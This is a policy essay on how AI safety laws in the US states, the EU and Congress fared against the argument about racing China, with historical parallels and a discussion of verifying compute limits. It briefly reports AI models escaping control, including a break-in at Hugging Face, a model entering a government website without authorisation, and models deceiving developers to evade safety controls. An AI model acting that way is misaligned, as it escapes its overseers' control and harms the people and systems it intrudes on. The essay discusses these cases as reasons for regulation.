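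Many popular AI laws don't count as passing despite the China objection. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all restricted chatbots in 2026, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, but the White House had already said it would not target state laws that protect children. The remaining cases met the objection in different forms. Senators heard it about the measure they were voting on. Europeans worried about American competitors at least as much as Chinese ones. In California, New York and Illinois, the objection was mainly an argument against state AI laws in general.

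### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was making it harder for American firms to compete with China, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium.

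Senate rules strictly limit what a budget bill may contain, so Ted Cruz's committee turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a version that applied to $500 million in new broadband funding. States that wanted a share would have had to pause their AI laws.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a local reason to object to the moratorium, because her state's music industry had won a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and performers. Critics said even this version would hurt consumers, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, and Blackburn withdrew her support. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from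 GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also written to Congress against the moratorium. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

The 99 votes to remove the moratorium greatly overstate the opposition to it. Cruz voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed, so not all 99 senators rejected his argument about China. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

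The moratorium's supporters used an argument about frontier AI to justify suspending state laws that mostly had nothing to do with it. A Tennessee law against copying a singer's voice, for example, hardly affects which country builds the most capable model. Blackburn could therefore oppose the moratorium without disputing its supporters' claims about China. The moratorium's defeat left states free to regulate AI but placed no new duties on developers.

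### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. That month, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

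In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter treatment. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Britain would have no such rules and that Europe was already far behind the Chinese and the Americans. This was the unilateral-handicap objection, but two of the three rivals he named were allies, so his argument was mostly about competitiveness.

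Supporters replied that if the models' makers did not have to check them, the job would fall to smaller European companies that built products on the models but could not inspect them. American and Chinese developers would also have to obey the Act when they sold in Europe.

The compromise put most of the burden on developers of the largest models. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for openly published models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though regulators can also consider other measures, such as the number of users. Few models exceeded that threshold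 in December 2023, and probably no European one did. Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A month earlier, more than 40 European executives had asked for a two-year pause, and Meta had refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

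These powers go well beyond those in any American state law. However, Europe was a less demanding test of the race argument because it had no lead over China to lose, although a French minister could still fear that the Act would threaten Mistral's future.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

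State Senator Scott Wiener then built a narrower bill, SB 53, around these ideas. It mainly covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out largely by itself.

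Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours. *Artificial intelligence models* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes both bills in enough detail to compare them.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
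|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Set protocols, including a way to shut the model down | The developer's own published framework |
| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing them | No ban |
| Independent audit | Required | None |
| Oversight | New board with power to make rules | Existing agencies that receive reports and advise |
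| Computing suppliers | Checks on customers who might train a covered model | No duties |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, a first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

Wiener gave up more as SB 53 moved through the legislature. An earlier version had required audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and covered developers with revenue above $100 million. Legislators also removed protection for contractors who report dangers and let companies keep risk assessments of their internal models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the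 Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The state Senate passed the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Opponents' warnings about China were about California's many AI bills as a group. Thierer told Congress, in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, that a patchwork of local policies would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" early in a race with China. He thought legislators in Sacramento and Albany should not set AI policy for the whole country.

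SB 53 partly answers this objection in two ways. The legislature's findings, printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory and more consistent. The law also lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Wiener said that the bill would show "that safety does not stifle success".

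### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

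Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's AI safety bill to be much closer to California's law, and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it the following year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws a week earlier. The administration had justified that order partly by citing the race with China. Hochul didn't respond to the China argument. In a post quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she wrote that the "federal government doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did.

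The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, has no ban on releasing dangerous models and defines the largest developers by revenue, as California does. The legislature kept some of what it wanted, including a requirement that developers report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe one has happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law takes effect in January 2027.

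In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York had dropped audit requirements. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). To win support, legislators delayed the audits by a year, clarified who could perform them and added protection for company secrets, according to Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). They also specified that the law created no new right to sue. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0.

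Trump had cited China in opposing state AI laws generally, but two trade groups that asked Pritzker for a veto did not mention it. Writing for the industry group NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* that qualified auditors did not exist and that developers would move to friendlier jurisdictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) made the same complaint about auditors in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). CCIA had warned Congress in 2021 about the national-security dangers of antitrust bills, but it may have judged that a governor would care more about whether companies could comply.

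The objection to audits had some merit, since nobody had agreed on standards for them. But the delay gives auditors until 2028 to develop some. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also points out that auditors only have to check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good.

### Why these measures passed

Low cost is the condition the three state laws most clearly share. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

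Support from developers helped in California and Illinois, because it was hard to argue that a rule would ruin companies that had asked for it. But such support isn't enough by itself, since SB 1047 failed even though Anthropic had cautiously supported it. Companies also had a reason to support the later laws. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that aligned laws in California, New York and Illinois could set a de facto national direction. Once a developer complies with California's law, a near copy adds little work, so the New York and Illinois laws are weaker evidence than independent victories would be.

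Child safety and states' rights mattered most in the fight over the moratorium. They brought in Republican governors who might never have supported a law on catastrophic risk. The expert report mattered mainly in California, where it gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill from the senator whose earlier bill he had vetoed. Legislators in New York and Illinois then borrowed much of the California law.

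Supporters in Illinois also argued for the law on security grounds, so a legislator worried about national security could see it as protection. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, which helped shape the bill, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

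Looking only at laws that passed makes these conditions seem more reliable than they are. Utah legislators considered a bill modelled on the laws in California and New York, but it stalled after the White House told them in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Democratic governors signed all three state laws. But Republican legislators in Illinois voted overwhelmingly for their state's bill, so the difference may have less to do with what Republicans think of such laws than with the president's influence over states his party runs.

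### Disclosure and delay

The American laws kept the duties that take little time and left out the earlier bills' bans on releasing dangerous models, and the audits in Illinois cannot block a release. We would expect this if the race argument fails only when its first premise, that the rule would slow American developers, is false. These victories therefore don't show that legislators have stopped fearing losing to China.

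The same pattern could have appeared without any fear of China. Bans and audits bring expense and legal risk, so companies would have lobbied against them anyway. These cases therefore can't show that the race argument removed the stronger provisions. Still, campaigners in the United States have not yet overcome that argument to pass a law that would cause a substantial delay. Europe is a partial exception because the Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from training the model or selling it in the United States.

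Disclosure laws can still constrain a developer. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model until safeguards work, SB 53 makes breaking that promise illegal. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it largely decides how much the law can slow it down.

The reporting duty in SB 53 also has a large gap. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. If an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, it would not count unless the model had deceived its developer to get round safety controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke would not count.

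Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that such modest laws could lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. California has begun to move towards stronger ones. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped control, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, his office announced the next steps towards compulsory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He seems to have been responding more to the incidents than to any new evidence about China. If those standards let the state delay a release, opponents will be able to raise the race argument against an American rule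 that does slow developers down.

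## Whether one country's victory lasts

A safety law can last in three senses. Legislators, courts and later presidents may leave it in force. The activity it restricts may stay in the country instead of moving abroad. And the danger may stay lower even if other countries carry on as before. Ireland's smoking ban has lasted in all three senses, partly because smoking in other countries doesn't affect the air in Irish pubs.

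The third sense is the hardest for AI. If a developer abroad built a system that escaped control, or that helped someone release a deadly virus, the country that had held back would suffer too, even though its rule was still in force and its own companies were obeying it.

How much one country's restraint helps depends on where the danger comes from. If each developer adds its own share of the danger, as in the earlier worked example, American restraint removes the American share for as long as the restraint lasts. If the danger comes from any developer reaching a certain level of capability, restraint mainly delays the danger. Suppose American labs would reach that level in January and Chinese labs seven months later. If the Americans stopped in December and the Chinese continued at the same pace, the danger would arrive seven months later than otherwise. That delay would help little unless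 somebody used it to make AI safer.

### An order that one signature undid

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the law also used for the 2020 order on meat plants. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Three days later, he told officials to review the policies that had resulted from it. In a later order, the White House called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

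One part of Biden's policy survived under Trump, whose administration renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute CAISI and had it continue testing models. The institute probably survived partly because it can measure Chinese models, which officials who want to beat China find more useful than compulsory reports from American companies.

### Washington against the states

State laws are harder for a president to remove. Trump's order of December 2025 described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which covered software used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. That law had little to do with which country builds the most capable model.

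Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Two other agencies were to look for ways to override state laws with federal rules. A commentary from WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets, found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline of 11 March. By late June the Commerce Department still had not published its list. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, did not propose a policy statement until that summer, and its example of a law that federal rules might override was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed.

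Colorado's retreat is the closest the order has come to a victory. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. One of its officials said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). LawFuel reported that a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, without deciding whether the law was valid. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

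The lawsuit probably sped up a change that was already coming. Colorado had postponed the law twice, and industry generally disliked it, as Crowell & Moring's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts. The replacement also followed the advice of a working group the governor had convened the previous autumn, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*.

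The government did less well in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that undress people in photographs. The Justice Department supported xAI there too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

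None of this stopped the states from regulating frontier models. New York finished its law three months after Trump's order, and Illinois passed a stronger one that summer. As WLF notes in its commentary, lawsuits can attack only one law at a time, and the challenger has to show that the law is illegal. The White House achieved more with a short memo to Utah's Republican legislators than its lawyers have so far achieved against any frontier law.

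### A federal rule in exchange for state powers

Unlike a president, Congress can override state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws the year before, drafted a bill that would preempt any state law that conflicts with it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more serious bargain on 4 June, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let them regulate how people sell and use AI. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI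 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The federal rules would be stronger than state rules in some respects. A model's escape from its developer's control could count as a critical incident even if it hurt nobody, which would close much of the gap in California's law. But the draft omits incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which California covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* makes this comparison and warns that many state laws do not separate development from use. If a state required a chatbot company to train its model differently to protect children, a court might have to decide whether the law regulated development or use.

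Safety advocates disagreed about the trade. Brad Carson, who founded the main pro-safety election network, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states had set into a maximum. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, considered the bill the most serious on AI safety so far. He relayed the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the country urgently needs a federal system for governing AI, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time.

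Carson's worry is reasonable. A three-year ban enacted in early 2027 would last until 2030, and frontier AI has changed greatly in less time. CAISI's powers under the draft would also expire after three years, so campaigners could have to defend the federal system just as the states regained their powers. But a federal statute would be harder to repeal than Biden's order, because repealing a statute normally takes both houses of Congress and the president.

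The sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Capitol Releases, they had reduced its preemption of state law during seven weeks of consultation and won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. Carson's organisation, ARI, still objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). One Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin, used the rivalry to argue for the bill, saying that America needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

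The bill went to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this to favour light regulation. Trump's veto power also makes some form of preemption hard to avoid, since that is what he most wants from an AI law.

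CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that some modest state laws mirror what companies already do. These laws may be the most likely to last, because companies would save little from repeal and so have little reason to fight for it.

### Have safety rules driven AI development abroad?

Opponents of state AI laws often predict that developers will leave. So far no frontier developer appears to have moved its training abroad because of a safety rule. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, and if either moved to Texas, California law would still apply to it as long as it had customers in California.

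European rules have temporarily kept some products from customers. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator intervened, and in 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both companies kept developing their models in the United States, as they had before. Britain's sow-stall ban, by contrast, pushed some pig production abroad.

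The clearest case of AI work crossing a border to escape a rule is Moonshot's use of computers in Thailand to get around export controls, if the White House is right about Kimi K3. American companies could also move work abroad if they faced a long halt at home. The rules they have faced so far have been too light to give them much reason to do so, so the lack of such moves is weak evidence of what would happen under a strict rule.

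### Nixon gives up germ weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing or possessing such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

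The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

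Nixon probably did not make a mistake, even though Moscow had done just what the unilateral-handicap objection predicts. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anybody from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines and detectors might have, and Nixon's policy allowed both. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation. Germ weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them. If the United States had perfected them, poorer countries could have copied them as a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

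Continuing the American programme would probably not have stopped the Soviet one either, because Moscow had been working on germ weapons since the 1920s. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme. He changed his mind only when he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. American restraint had done little to reassure him because he had no way to check it.

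The United States was wrong to trust a treaty that nobody could verify. Western governments did not grasp the size of the Soviet programme until another Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Every president since Nixon has kept his decision in place, and Congress later made it a crime to develop biological weapons. The decision also ended the risk of accidents and theft from America's own arsenal. But Americans remained exposed to Soviet biological weapons for twenty years, so the decision lasted in the first sense and only partly in the third.

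### A test ban without a treaty

Nuclear tests had more military value than germ weapons, because designers used them to develop warheads and check old ones. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended his country's tests in October 1991. A year later the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause, to be followed by strict limits on testing and, from late 1996, a ban that would end if another country tested. President Clinton kept extending the pause, and the United States never carried out the tests the law still allowed. He also signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

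India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which lifted the ban on testing in American law, but later presidents kept the moratorium. America had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so a general halt preserved an American advantage in knowledge. The government also paid for the weapons laboratories to use supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction in place of full tests. This meant that the people best placed to demand new tests had large budgets for working without them. Each year the laboratories' directors report on whether the weapons still work without full tests.

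America's moratorium on nuclear testing had lasted 33 years when Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1990, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020, but the body that monitors the unratified test-ban treaty said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with one. The American moratorium now depends on presidential policy, and the president has publicly questioned whether America's rivals are keeping to theirs.

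### Landmines return to Russia's borders

More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which often kill civilians long after a war ends. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Finland joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the military judgement behind the Mine Ban Treaty. Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland's parliament approved the decision by 157 votes to 18. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

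The treaty protected people while it applied, because a mine that Finland doesn't lay can't injure a Finnish farmer, whatever Russia does. The five countries left because they came to believe the mines might help keep Russian troops out. A government can sincerely give up a weapon it considers nearly useless, then change its mind when a neighbour starts a war.

### What kept restraint in place

| | Germ weapons | Nuclear tests | Landmines |
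|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Moderate | Seemed low until the war in Ukraine |
| Substitute | Nuclear deterrence and vaccines | Simulation and laboratory experiments | Other weapons and allies |
| Institutions behind the rule | A treaty, later criminal law | Well-funded laboratories | A treaty and campaign groups |
| Did the rival stop? | No, it cheated | Largely, though America now accuses China | Russia never joined |
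| Result | American restraint has lasted since 1969 | Lasted more than 30 years, now in doubt | Five countries left |

A rival's restraint helps a ban last, but the United States gave up germ weapons without it because they were worth so little to the country. A long halt on frontier AI has almost none of these advantages. The models have great military and commercial value, Chinese developers have not agreed to stop, and a general who wants a more capable model has no obvious substitute. Even if campaigners won such a halt, it would be in constant danger of repeal.

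Testing and disclosure rules are more likely to last. They take away little that the armed forces want, and CAISI and a new auditing industry would have their own reasons to defend them. A government could also help a slower pace last by paying AI companies and researchers to do large amounts of safety work, an approach modeled on the nuclear laboratories. Some of the people who would otherwise press for faster development would then have a stake in restraint.

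A country can also protect itself from dangerous models that others build, much as Nixon's policy left room for vaccines. In June 2026 Transformer reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had urged Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such a law could stop a terrorist from buying the ingredients of a virus from an American supplier, whichever country's AI helped design the virus.

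## Reciprocal, conditional and extraterritorial rules

A country can give up biological weapons alone because it loses so little by doing so. Where a country would lose more by adopting an AI rule, campaigners can draft the rule so that it requires the same restraint from China, or so that it stops binding Americans if China does not show that restraint.

Under a reciprocal rule, two or more countries each accept a restriction in exchange for the others accepting it. A US–China version might read, "Neither party shall allow anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless inspectors from both parties have checked the run." Such a rule counters the second premise of the race argument, that China would not slow down.

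A conditional rule starts, continues or ends depending on what another country does. For example, a rule could read, "American developers shall train no model above 10²⁷ operations for 90 days, and this limit shall continue for each further 90 days only if the President certifies that China is keeping to it too." This gives China a reason to slow down, but it mainly counters the third premise, that China's gain would last. If China ignored the limit, the United States would lose at most three months of its seven- or eight-month lead.

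An extraterritorial rule applies to foreign producers, usually by making compliance a condition of selling in the market. It might read, "No company shall sell or host a frontier model here, wherever its developer trained it, unless an independent auditor has confirmed that the developer follows a published safety plan." Such a rule also counters the second premise, but only for Chinese companies that want American customers.

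### What inspectors would have to count

In a July 2026 statement, AI company employees asked for the means to make a reciprocal rule work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, printed the text in *Import AI 467* and counted about 1,337 signatories, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government's help because the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development.

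To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would first have to count chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 29,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 for 100 days, since each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a data centre of that size. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could trace many of them from the factory. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

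Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could check a random sample of chips. If a country had a million registered chips and secretly used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 29,000.

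That method works only for chips the inspectors know about. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, inspectors who visited every data centre in China would have missed it.

A training run is also hard to define. Developers now improve models a great deal after the first long run, partly by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results, and this work can look much like serving customers. Better algorithms also make a fixed limit less effective each year. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, a model that took 29,000 chips to train would take about 3,200 two years later, so the limit would soon permit models it was meant to prevent.

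*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with some confidence, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology. For now, the United States and China could declare their large data centres, exchange visits and monitor power use. Those steps would probably expose a large, prolonged violation but not a small one.

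### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect Beijing to sign an agreement and cheat. American courts would make American companies obey it, they argue, while the Communist Party would see that Chinese companies did not. They also think that inspection is close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon. They would instead deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing for as long as possible. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains the argument about inspection.)

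The point about courts is a good one, because a Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to foreigners would face far more danger than an American who did the same. Methods that rely on whistleblowers would therefore work less well in China. The point about briefs and emails concerns how people use a finished model, but a limit on training restricts the computing used to make it.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also needs much of the monitoring they consider hopeless. To deny China computing power, officials must know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that enforcement has gaps, and cite at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an opponent of arms control with China, introduced a bill to make exported AI chips report their location, using technology that a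 treaty would also need.

Soviet compliance with arms treaties was mixed. Moscow cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no routine inspections. The INF Treaty had them, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Inspections evidently helped, but governments still needed intelligence about what a rival had failed to declare.

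Talks can also be useful to a government that distrusts the other side. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

### The September summit

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government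 promised to limit training, slow development or restrict any model.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the website had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether to warn Beijing, how quickly, and how to convince it that the intrusion was an accident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) relays a warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

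Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed firmer rules on incidents. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (what the November dialogue will discuss) said that the two countries should define a major risk and agree which events to report, how fast, and what happens when somebody fails to report one. These were a commentator's suggestions, though the account had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. They show at least that some Chinese commentators want binding duties.

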